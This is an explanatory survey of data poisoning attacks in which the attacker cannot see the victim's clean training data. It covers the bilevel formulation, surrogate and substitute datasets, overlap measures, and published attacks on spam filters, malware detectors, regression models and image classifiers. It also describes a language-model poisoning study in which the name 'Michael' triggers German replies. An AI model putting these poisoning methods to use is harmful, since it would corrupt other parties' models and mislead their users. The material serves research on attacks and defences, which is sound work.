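# Data Poisoning Without Access to the Victim's Clean Training Data

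## Data poisoning and what the attacker may know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine learning model's training set so that the party training the model (the victim) ends up with a model that does something the attacker wanted. Many published attacks assume that the attacker can first read the rest of the training set, but an outsider usually can't. For example, a spammer can send mail to a company and hope that some of it ends up in the training set of the company's filter, but the spammer never sees the other mail in that set. Such an attacker has to guess what the unseen data looks like.

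### Training, and how poison gets in

Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, models that assign an input such as an email or a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier's behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. To set them, the victim gathers examples with their right answers, called labels, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labels. Training a language model works in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the label.

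Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so many victims start from one that somebody else has trained on a big general data set. They keep most of it fixed as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and train only a small classifier on top with their own data. The first stage is called pre-training and the second is called fine-tuning. The final model therefore depends on two training sets, and an attacker may know one without knowing the other.

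NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poison can enter wherever the victim collects data from outside, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open data sets, web scraping and outside vendors as routes. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and Najibi, 2018) points out that an attacker can leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a scraper to pick them up. The paper's poisoned images were also clean-label, meaning a human checker would find nothing wrong with their labels.

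Adding examples takes much less access than altering them. An attacker would have to break into the victim's database to alter an example already in it, so *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) treats altering examples as the less realistic assumption.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates attackers' three usual aims with a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed limit signs. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy by shifting the boundary between the two classes, so that the model mistakes many stop signs for speed limit signs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one particular stop sign without changing how it classifies the others. A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any stop sign that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger, while it still classifies signs without the trigger normally.

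Indiscriminate damage shows up in the victim's ordinary accuracy checks, as NIST notes, whereas targeted and backdoor poisoning can pass them. A backdoor attacker must also be able to put the trigger into an input once the model is in use. Targeted poisoning does not require this access, which *MetaPoison* (2020) describes as an advantage.

### The two-level problem

An attacker looking for the best possible poison faces one optimisation problem with another inside it. Write D for the clean training data (everything in the training set that the attacker did not supply or alter), P for the poison, θ for the model's parameters, L for the training loss and A for the attacker's goal, a score that is high when the model does what the attacker wants. Then the attacker must

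choose P to maximise A(θ\*),

where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ).

The second line is ordinary training, in which the victim fits the model to the clean data and the poison together. The attacker can shift θ\* only by changing P. Researchers call this a bilevel problem, and it remains a standard formulation. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it for poisoning in general, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) presents it as a game between attacker and learner.

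Only A changes with the attacker's aim. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's loss on a held-out batch of ordinary examples. For a targeted attack, A measures whether the model gives the chosen input the label the attacker wants and still does well on other inputs. A backdoor attack uses the same measure, with inputs carrying the trigger in place of the chosen input.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. They took an example of one class, gave it the label of the other and added it to the training set. They then trained the classifier, calculated which small change to the poison would most increase the loss on 500 held-out examples, and made that change. They repeated these steps until the loss stopped rising. On pairs of handwritten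 digits, with 100 clean training images, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed. The poison rate, the share of the training set that is poison, was about 1%.

Every pass through that loop trains a model on D. When D contains one poison image among 101, nearly all of the training loss comes from examples the attacker did not choose, and the attacker must know those examples to calculate the next step. Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker had this knowledge, but called this "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They suggested that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set from the same distribution.

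Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, wrote the substitution into the equations. The attacker collects substitute data D̂ from a similar source and splits them into two parts with no example in common. One part, D̂₁, stands in for the clean training data, and the other, D̂₂, serves to measure the damage. The problem becomes:

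choose P to maximise A(θ̂), measured on D̂₂,

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(D̂₁ ∪ P, θ).

The victim still trains on D ∪ P. The attacker has found the best poison for a surrogate model, θ̂, and hopes that it also works on the victim's model, θ\*. The attacker can measure success on the surrogate (perceived success) but not on the victim's model (actual success). Poison that exploits an accidental feature of D̂₁ may work well on the surrogate and have no effect on the victim's model.

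As a toy example, suppose the "model" is just the average of n numbers, and the attacker may add one number to bring the average to exactly t. If the clean numbers average m, the right poison is (n + 1)t − nm. An attacker who only has a substitute dataset D̂ with average m̂ will use m̂ in place of m, and the victim's average will miss t by n(m − m̂)/(n + 1), which is almost the whole difference between the two averages. This difference tends to shrink as the samples grow if both come from the same source, but collecting more of D̂ may not help if it comes from a different one.

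If the attacker only wants to push the average as high as possible, and the victim rejects numbers above 10, the best poison is 10, whatever the clean numbers are. Seeing D therefore helps most when the attacker's goal requires a precise effect.

### Three uses for the clean data

In the equations, the attacker uses D to predict the victim's model. A substitute dataset can serve this purpose without sharing any examples with D, as long as training on it produces a similar model. Some attacks don't require this prediction. In the simplest backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a fixed patch onto some images and gives them the target label, without training a surrogate model.

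Shafahi and colleagues avoid the need for training data in another way. They change an image of one class very slightly, until its features nearly match those of the target image, so that a classifier trained on those features gives the target the poison's label. The quantity they minimise depends on the feature extractor but not on any training examples. If the victim uses a public extractor, the attacker can download it. Otherwise, the attacker must pre-train a substitute, which requires data.

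The attacker's second use for the victim's clean data is as raw material for the poison. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker picks random examples from the victim's clean training set and replaces them with altered versions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made their poison from five ship images in the victim's fine-tuning set. An attacker without access to that set can often use other images of ships. Adding poisoned examples has a slightly different effect from replacing existing ones, because all the clean examples stay in the training set.

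With access to the clean data D, the attacker could also identify which examples will counteract the poison. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on the training examples that lie on its margin or on the wrong side of it; removing the others would not move it. An attacker who can see D knows which examples those are and can place the poison to counter them. In a targeted attack on a picture of a frog, correctly labelled frogs that look like the target counteract the poison. A substitute dataset from the same source gives some idea of how many there will be, but the attacker would need D itself to know whether it contains three close lookalikes or none.

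Clean data can also make poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German. Every request in this poison contained the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. After training on the poison alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the poison mixed with 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Without clean data, twenty times as much poison produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

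Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poison alone, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to attribute the German to the task. When clean lists without the name are added, the task also appears without German, so training attributes the German to the name instead. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poison in task and format. An attacker who tests poison alone, or with poorly matched clean examples, could therefore discard an attack that would have worked.

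### How much of the data the attacker knows

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) names the main cases. A data-oblivious attacker knows the distribution but must choose the poison without seeing the sample the victim drew from it. A data-aware attacker sees the whole sample before choosing the poison, and a partially aware attacker sees some fraction of it. Experiments need a further case, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or emails. In experiments, the attacker holds a disjoint substitute, which is a sample from the same or a similar source that shares no example with D.

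The toy average gives rough numbers for these cases. Suppose the victim holds 100 numbers from a source with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker again aims for an exact average.

| What the attacker knows | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| The distribution only | 0.10 |
| A disjoint substitute of 100 numbers | 0.14 |
| The distribution and half of the victim's numbers | 0.07 |
| All of the victim's numbers | 0 |

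The substitute dataset does worse than exact knowledge of the distribution because it adds its own sampling noise. Seeing half of the real data removes less than a third of an oblivious attacker's error. These proportions apply to averages and may not hold for neural networks.

Real situations fall at various points on this scale. When several parties jointly train a model under cryptographic protection, each sees only its own data. Deng and colleagues class this case as oblivious, even when a party also has a pool of data from the true distribution. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can view and modify only their own portion of the training set. When data arrive in a stream, an attacker may know everything that has arrived so far but nothing that is still to come. Deng and colleagues also cite earlier work on "blind" attackers, who fall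 below the bottom of the scale because they do not know even the distribution.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows all the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the parameters at every step of training. Few real attackers could know nearly this much. The assumption suits work on defences, since a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against attackers who know less and make the same kinds of change.

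### Not knowing the model

Apart from lacking the data, an attacker may not know the victim's architecture (the design of the network) or training settings. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the learning algorithm but must find surrogate data from one who knows the data, perhaps because they are public, but must find a surrogate learner. The first attacker usually has to estimate the victim's trained parameters as well, since those depend on the data. NIST, however, includes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, which could happen if the parameters became public and the data did not. The attacker in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* has access to the victim's training examples but does not know the network or how the victim trains it.

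The common label "black-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker lacks access to the victim's model, its training data, or both. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) use it for an attacker with no access to the victim's model, but in most of their experiments this attacker knows the entire dataset used to pre-train the victim's feature extractor. A high success rate in a black-box test may therefore show only that the poison transfers between architectures. If an experiment withholds both the data and the architecture from the attacker, a drop in success can't be attributed to either one alone.

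### Measuring overlap

Experiments on partial knowledge usually report an overlap, the share of examples that the attacker's and the victim's data have in common. The share needs a denominator, and there are two candidates:

overlap as a share of the victim's data = |D̂ ∩ D| / |D|

overlap as a share of the attacker's data = |D̂ ∩ D| / |D̂|

If an attacker holds 24,000 images, all from a victim's set of 48,000, the attacker knows 50% of the victim's data, but 100% of the attacker's images come from the victim's set.

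Zhu and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the attacker's surrogate models on the first 2,400 images of each class and tested the poison against victim models with three different pre-training sets.

| Victim's images in each class | Victim's total | Images in common | Share of the victim's data | Share of the attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
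| 1 to 4,800 | 48,000 | 24,000 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,201 to 3,600 | 24,000 | 12,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,401 to 4,800 | 24,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues label both of the first two settings "50%", which is correct as a share of the victim's data. The share of the attacker's data that the victim also has is different. In the first setting, where the victim's set is larger, the surrogate models are trained only on images from that set, while in the second, half of their training images are not in the victim's set. The victim also has twice as much training data in the first setting, so a difference in attack success between the two could have more than one cause. Aghakhani and colleagues later gave the attacker and victim training sets of equal size, which makes the two shares equal.

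An attacker can also have a high overlap with the victim's data and still know little that is useful. Suppose an attacker has scraped ten million images from the web, including all 48,000 of the victim's. The overlap is 100% of the victim's data but only about 0.5% of the attacker's. Unless the attacker can tell which images the victim chose, having all of them is of little use for predicting the victim's model.

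In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, the overlap percentages refer only to the pre-training set. The victims then fine-tuned on 500 other images, and the attacker made the poison from five ship images among those 500. So even at 0% overlap, the attacker started with five of the victim's own images.

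## The first attacks with substitute data, 2008 to 2018

### Word lists against a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, without using any of the victim's mail. In their scenario, the attacker sends emails with specially chosen text, and the victim correctly labels them as spam and trains the filter on them. The attacker wants the filter to discard so much legitimate mail that the victim turns it off and sees all the spam.

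SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). Apart from some smoothing for rare words, the score is

score(w) = (S_w / S) / (S_w / S + H_w / H),

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and S_w and H_w are the numbers of each that contain the word w. To judge a new email, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of its words, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and labels the email legitimate, unsure or spam.

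Suppose the victim has 5,000 emails of each kind, and some word occurs in 10 legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 emails containing the word, its score rises to 0.91, which makes it strong evidence of spam. A more common word, found in 100 legitimate emails and no spam, rises from 0 to 0.50, and the filter stops taking it into account. The poison rate is only 1%, but most words occur in so few emails that 101 more change their scores greatly.

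Nelson and colleagues point out that adding a word to the poison doesn't change the scores of the other words, and that raising a word's score never makes an email containing it look more legitimate. Adding more words therefore never weakens the attack, and the best possible poison contains every word that might occur in the victim's mail. They compared three word lists.

| Word list | Number of words | What the attacker assumes about the victim's mail | Effect on legitimate mail |
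|---|---|---|---|
| Aspell, an English dictionary | 98,568 | It is in English | Fewer errors than with the Usenet list, but still enough at a 1% poison rate to make the filter useless to most people |
| The commonest words in Usenet newsgroup posts | 90,000 | It resembles informal written English | 36% misclassified at a 1% poison rate |
| Every possible word (simulated) | No limit | Nothing is missing from the list | The filter soon marks all of it as spam |

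The Usenet posts, which were not emails, are an early example of substitute data. The Usenet and Aspell lists share about 61,000 words, which is 68% of the Usenet list and 62% of the Aspell list. Nelson and colleagues attribute the Usenet list's advantage to slang and common misspellings, which appear in emails but not in dictionaries.

The idea of poisoning a filter with ordinary words was a few years older. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

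Because the attacker didn't know the victim's vocabulary, the poison emails had to contain a very large number of words. At a poison rate of 2%, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. They were also easy to catch. Nelson and colleagues tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if it harms the filter too much. In a preliminary test, this defence caught every word-list email without rejecting any ordinary spam.

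They also tried a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to discard a particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and guesses some of its words. With 300 poison emails, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails, and success rose as the attacker guessed more of the words. This was an early measurement of how much partial knowledge helps an attacker, though the knowledge was of the target email rather than the clean training data.

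Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives a longer account of these experiments. He found that the size of the training set (2,000 or 10,000 emails) and the proportion of spam in it made little difference, so the attacker doesn't need to know those either. The results for the targeted attack are less certain because the two accounts disagree. For an attacker who guesses half of the words and sends 100 emails to an inbox of 5,000, Nelson and colleagues report that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time, while Barreno reports nearly 100%.

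### Surrogate data, surrogate learners

Biggio and colleagues suggested using surrogate training data in 2012, citing the spam filter attack, but did not test the idea. They presented their own full-knowledge results as a worst case.

One of their demonstrations is still relevant. They took 50 clean points in a plane, half from each class, and confined the poison point to a square. When the classifier could only draw a straight boundary, the attack pushed the poison point into a corner of the square, because the error kept growing as the point moved outwards. The clean data determined which corner, but not the point's exact position. When the boundary could curve, the attack stopped at a peak in the error, whose position depends on where the clean points lie.

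By 2017 the suggestion had become part of a standard scheme. Muñoz-González and colleagues, including Biggio, list four things an attacker may know and name three combinations of them.

| Setting | Clean training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | Replaced by substitute data | Known | Known | Estimated from the substitute data |
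| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | Known | Known | Replaced by another algorithm | Estimated with the other algorithm |

The surrogate-learner setting also covers an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but can't work out how to optimise poison against it. No row covers an attacker who knows neither the data nor the algorithm, although this is probably the usual situation for an outsider. In all three rows, the attacker also knows the features, which for a spam filter would mean knowing which words it counts.

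### A direct comparison on malware

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) made the comparison that the 2012 paper had not made. The victim trains a model to recognise PDF files that carry malicious code. The model's features are the counts of 114 keywords in a file's internal structure, each capped at 20 and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

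They tested three standard ways to fit such a model, LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which penalise large weights differently. LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, so it also selects which features to use. The elastic net combines the penalties of the other two.

Xiao and colleagues trained the victim on 300 files and measured its errors on 5,000 others. The full-knowledge attacker optimised the poison against the victim's 300 files. The limited-knowledge attacker optimised it against a separate sample of 300 files, training a surrogate model at every step. The finished poison was then added to the victim's set. Xiao and colleagues repeated this with five pairs of training and test sets and five surrogate sets.

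The two attackers' results did not differ substantially. Adding 75 poison files to the 300 clean ones, a poison rate of 20%, raised LASSO's error rate from 2% to about 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. At a poison rate under 5%, LASSO already chose its features almost at random.

Xiao and colleagues don't quantify any gap between the attackers, so there could be a small one. They also don't say whether they kept the victim's and attacker's samples separate, but this probably matters little. They drew both from a pool of about 10,900 files, and two independent draws of 300 would share about eight files, or 3% of each set.

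Drawing both samples from the same pool is more of a limitation. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could collect malware with honeypots, machines left vulnerable on purpose so that malware will infect them. An attacker's honeypots may collect different files from the victim's, and this experiment did not test that kind of mismatch. The researchers also gave the attacker the list of 114 keywords, which they had extracted from files in the same collection.

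Muñoz-González and colleagues defined the surrogate-data setting but did not test it. They compared perfect knowledge with surrogate learners, and in both cases the attacker optimised the poison on the victim's own training set. The experiments covered spam and ransomware detection, with 100 training examples and ten random splits. On the spam data, at a poison rate of 15%, perfect-knowledge poison raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and that of a neural network with ten hidden units to 25%.

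Poison made for one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, and somewhat less well on the neural network. Poison made for the neural network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. These results show how much effectiveness an attacker loses by not knowing the victim's algorithm. Unlike the results of Xiao and colleagues, they don't measure the loss from not seeing the victim's data.

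### Regression with a substitute training set

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues made a second measurement in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). They attacked linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Their models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin from patient records, interest rates from loan records, and prices from house sale records. They took 1,400 records from each dataset and trained on a third of them, or about 470. They rescaled all features and predicted values to between 0 and 1.

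The optimised attack by Jagielski and colleagues improves the poison in small steps, like that of Biggio and colleagues, but the attacker does this entirely on the substitute data D̂. The attacker copies random records from D̂, gives each a false target value (usually 0 if the true one was high and 1 if it was low), and refits the regression to D̂ and the poison after each change. Only the finished poison goes into the victim's real data. A full-knowledge attacker does the same with D in place of D̂. In most cases the attack adjusts the target value as well as the features, whereas earlier attacks on classifiers kept the poison's label fixed. With full knowledge and a poison rate of 20%, the optimised attack changed the median patient's warfarin dose by 139% under LASSO.

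They also designed a much simpler statistical attack. The attacker draws random feature values from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance (how strongly the features vary together) as the training data. The attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1, gets the victim model's prediction for the resulting point, and labels the point 0 or 1, whichever is further from that prediction. On the house data this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the optimised attack. It usually did less damage, although it beat the optimised attack by 11% in one case.

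Jagielski and colleagues measured how hiding the training data from an attacker affects poisoning. They made poison from a substitute training set, added it to the real one, and divided the resulting error by the error from an attack with full knowledge of the training data. A ratio above 1 means the substitute data produced the more damaging poison. The ratios are averages over five runs.

| Data | Features | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
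|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | 167 | Optimised | 1.092 | 1.301 |
| | | Statistical | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | 89 | Optimised | 1.028 | 1.100 |
| | | Statistical | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| House prices | 275 | Optimised | 1.779 | 0.479 |
| | | Statistical | 1.034 | 0.886 |

Ten of the twelve ratios lie between 0.88 and 1.31, and seven are above 1, meaning the attacker did better with less information. This can happen because the optimised attack finds only a local maximum, and a different starting set can lead to a higher one. Had the full-knowledge attack found the best possible poison, a substitute could have beaten it only by chance in the test data. The ratios therefore reflect the unreliability of the search as well as the effect of hiding the training data, and the two are hard to separate with five runs.

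In the worst result, 0.479, the attacker lost about half of the effect, but the remaining damage can still be large. In another of their experiments, full-knowledge poison multiplied the error of ridge regression on the house data by 60. If full-knowledge poison had the same effect here, the poison made from substitute data would have multiplied the error by about 29.

### Where the mean and covariance come from

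Jagielski and colleagues present the statistical attack as needing very little information, but they estimate the mean and covariance from the training data, which an outsider can't see. In the same paper they criticise earlier defences for assuming that the defender knows the mean and covariance of the clean data, because such information is "typically unavailable" in practice. Attackers are unlikely to have these statistics if defenders usually can't get them.

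The transfer experiment gives partial evidence that estimates from a similar sample are good enough. The attacker there worked from a substitute set, and the statistical attack kept between 89% and 111% of its effect. An attacker might also get estimates from published summaries. A hospital that keeps its patient records private may still publish average ages and doses, though it is less likely to publish a full covariance matrix.

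The attack also requires access to a trained model's predictions. An attacker could query the victim's current model if the victim retrains periodically, or use a surrogate model.

### Why the substitute worked so well

A small example shows why an attacker may lose so little. The clean data consists of 100 points with x spread evenly from 0 to 1 and y = 0.3 + 0.6x. The attacker can add ten points anywhere in the unit square, a poison rate of 9%, and wants to make the fitted line as wrong as possible.

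The slope of a fitted line is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all points, divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the clean data, the slope is 5.10/8.50 = 0.60. Adding ten poison points at x = 1, y = 0 lowers the slope to 2.37/10.77 = 0.22, and the line's height at x = 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

The attacker chose that corner because it is the furthest from the clean line. The line passes 0.9 above it, 0.7 below the corner at x = 0, y = 1, and much closer to the other two corners. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the line runs to choose correctly.

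Now suppose the real points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker has a different sample of 100 points. The attacker might estimate the line from this sample as y = 0.32 + 0.57x. The corner furthest from this line is still x = 1, y = 0, so the attacker sends the same ten points as with full knowledge and does the same damage. Only the attacker's forecast is wrong, because the surrogate model's slope falls to 0.19 while the victim's falls to about 0.22.

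The attacker would choose the wrong corner only if the substitute data led them to estimate the height of the line at x = 0.5 as less than 0.5. The true height is 0.6, and an estimate from 100 such points is typically off by only 0.01. If the true height were close to 0.5, different samples would often lead to different corners, but either choice would do nearly the same damage.

The statistical attack needs even less information. In this example, it would put about half of the poison at x = 1, y = 0 and half at x = 0, y = 1. With five points at each location, the slope falls to 0.24, and the average squared change in the line's height is about 70% of the change from putting all ten points in the best corner. The mean of x affects only how the attack divides the points between the two locations.

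As with the toy average, an attacker who wants an exact result would do worse. To bring the slope to exactly 0.40, the attacker would need to set y = 0.43 for the ten points at x = 1. An attacker relying on the estimated line above would choose 0.49 and get a slope of 0.426.

Another reason substitute data can work against linear regression is that the fitted line depends on the data only through the averages of x, y, x² and xy. Two samples with the same four averages give the same line, even if they have no points in common, and averages over 100 points from the same source are usually close. The optimised attack likewise uses the clean data only through averages of this kind when it calculates the effect of moving a poison record.

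The number of averages grows quickly with the number of features. The house data have 275 features, so the fit can depend on up to about 38,500 averages, estimated from around 470 records. Two samples of that size can give noticeably different models, which may be why the two extreme ratios, 1.779 and 0.479, both come from the house data. Only the optimised attack produced these ratios, which fits this explanation because the statistical attack makes much less use of the details of the sample. Jagielski and colleagues leave these exceptions for future work.

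An attacker could easily poison the spam filter without seeing its training data, even though it had tens of thousands of features, because each word's score depends on that word alone and adding more words never weakens the attack. The difficulty therefore depends on both the number of features and whether the attacker can push every part of the poison to an extreme, as with corners and word lists, or must balance the parts against each other. Even a linear model can be hard to poison this way. Deng and colleagues later constructed a feature-selection problem in which hiding the data protects the model.

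### A first attempt on a larger network

Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried their attack on a convolutional neural network, a standard design for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. They trained it on 1,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poison images, a poison rate of just under 1%. They gave the attacker full knowledge and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. The network's error rate rose slightly, but not significantly. With the same amount of data and poison, the attack raised the error rate of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%.

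The poison images made for logistic regression had visible changes, while those made for the convolutional network looked identical to the originals. Any effect of the latter would have had to come from fine details of how the network responds to an image. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poison made for the network affected logistic regression no more than randomly mislabelled images did.

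Muñoz-González and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept and suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least to very small amounts of poison. The result doesn't show whether hiding the training data would protect a deep network, because the attack barely worked even with access to that data. Researchers could test this only once they had an attack that succeeded against deep networks when the attacker had full knowledge.

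## The first tests with part of the victim's data, 2018

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues presented a targeted attack that succeeded against a convolutional network in 70% of attempts when the attacker had full knowledge. They then measured how often the attack still worked when the attacker had only part of the victim's training set, or a different sample instead. They ran these tests on photographs and Android apps.

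### Four dimensions of attacker strength

Suciu and colleagues considered the labels "white-box" and "black-box" too rigid to describe real attackers. A commercial malware detector, for example, may use a well-known type of model, private training data, and a mix of public and secret features. They therefore describe an attacker along four dimensions, abbreviated FAIL.

| Dimension | What it describes | Example of a limit |
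|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features the attacker can read | A malware detector uses secret reputation scores |
| Algorithm | The learning algorithm the attacker uses to make poison | The attacker has to guess the design of the victim's network |
| Instances | The labelled examples the attacker holds | The victim's malware collection is private |
| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change | The attacker can post tweets about a software flaw but can't edit the official databases of flaws |

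Leverage can matter even when the attacker knows everything. The example in the table comes from a model that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded against this model only 6% of the time, which Suciu and colleagues attribute to the features the attacker couldn't change.

The instances dimension concerns the attacker's dataset D̂, so it is the one that describes an attacker who can't see the clean training data. Suciu and colleagues place an attacker on it by asking whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known examples are enough to train a good classifier. The dimension therefore covers both overlap with the training set and sample size, although an attacker can have a lot of one and little of the other.

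### How the StingRay attack works

In the attack, called StingRay, the attacker doesn't control how the victim labels the poison. One victim is Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin is a linear model that adds up the weights of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and flags the app if the total is too high. The target is a malicious app that the attacker wants Drebin to label benign.

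1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on D̂.
2. The attacker picks a random example from D̂ that lies close to the target and already has the desired label. This is the base example, here a benign app.
3. The attacker copies the base and moves some of its features toward the target's. For Drebin, this means adding ten of the target's features.
4. The attacker measures how much the new poison harms the surrogate model and discards it if the harm is too large.
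5. The attacker retrains the surrogate on D̂ and the poison made so far. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the surrogate gives the target the desired label, or until the attacker reaches a maximum number of poisons.
6. The attacker launches the attack only if it worked on the surrogate without lowering overall performance too much.

Because the poison is mostly a benign app, it usually gets a benign label. Suciu and colleagues checked this with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. According to their longer *Technical Report* (2018), 10,536 of the 11,847 (89%) poisoned apps built from benign apps still passed as benign.

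The attacker doesn't have to copy the most suspicious features. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019), which reimplements StingRay, describes the poisons as copies of existing examples with their less informative features changed. Each poison copies a different random selection of the target's features. If the target has 40 features and the attacker makes 50 poisons, each feature appears in about 12 poisons labelled benign, although no single poison looks much like the target. Training lowers the weights of all 40 features, and the target's total may fall below the threshold.

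For photographs, the attacker alters the base image to bring its features closer to the target's, much as Shafahi and colleagues do. The two papers share two authors.

Suciu and colleagues switched off step 4 in all the tests of partial knowledge to remove one possible source of differences. The results therefore don't show how well an attacker with little data could judge which poisons to discard.

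The two victims also trained differently. The malware victim trained from scratch on clean apps and up to 425 poisons, a poison rate of at most 0.5%. The image victim had already trained on clean photographs, and the attacker then fed it up to 64 poisons in small batches. Shafahi and colleagues object that poison made up at least 12.5% of each batch, which an outsider may be unable to arrange. The image attack might therefore succeed less often if the victim shuffled the poison into the whole training set.

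### Results on photographs

Suciu and colleagues report three success rates. The first is perceived success. The second is actual success, which here counts only attempts that worked on both the surrogate and the victim, because the attacker would launch only those that had worked on the surrogate. The third is the share that would have worked on the victim if the attacker had launched every attempt. All three appear to be shares of all attempts, because perceived and actual success are both 50% on malware with full knowledge, and actual success would be 100% if it were a share of launched attacks only.

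The image tests used CIFAR-10, with 100 target images and a victim that trained on 50,000.

| What the attacker holds | Overlap, share of victim's data | Overlap, share of attacker's data | Perceived | Actual | If always launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 of the victim's images | 70% | 100% | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| All 50,000 of the victim's images | 100% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 74% |
| 40,000 of the victim's images and 5,000 others | 80% | 89% | 82% | 69% | 74% |
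| 40,000 of the victim's images and 10,000 others | 80% | 80% | 70% | 62% | 68% |

Perceived success is higher than actual success in every row, even when the attacker knows everything. Suciu and colleagues traced the gap under full knowledge to randomness in the training software, which processes the examples in a varying order. Eight attacks that worked on the surrogate failed on the victim, and four that failed on the surrogate would have worked on the victim. Retraining alone thus changed 12 of the 100 outcomes. When the attacker lacked 20% or 30% of the victim's images, 13 to 18 outcomes changed, so the missing data made little difference.

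Missing data seemed to matter much more in a test of an evasion attack, which alters an input after training instead of poisoning the training set. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge and 18% of the time when the attacker had 70% of the training set. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of the missing data. The full-knowledge attacker's perceived success exactly matched the result on the victim, which suggests that this attacker used the victim's own network, while the other attacker had to train a separate one.

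### Results on Android malware

Suciu and colleagues made 1,717 attempts against Drebin, each with a different malicious app as the target.

| What the attacker holds | Overlap, share of victim's data | Perceived | Actual | If always launched | Average number of poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,514 of the victim's apps | 10% | 69% | 27% | 27% | 57 |
| All 85,148 of the victim's apps | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77 |
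| 8,514 other apps | 0% | 53% | 21% | 24% | 62 |
| 43,865 other apps | 0% | 36% | 29% | 39% | 100 |

The average number of poisons covers only successful attacks. The attackers with 8,514 or 43,865 other apps used substitute data that did not overlap with the victim's data but came from the same distribution.

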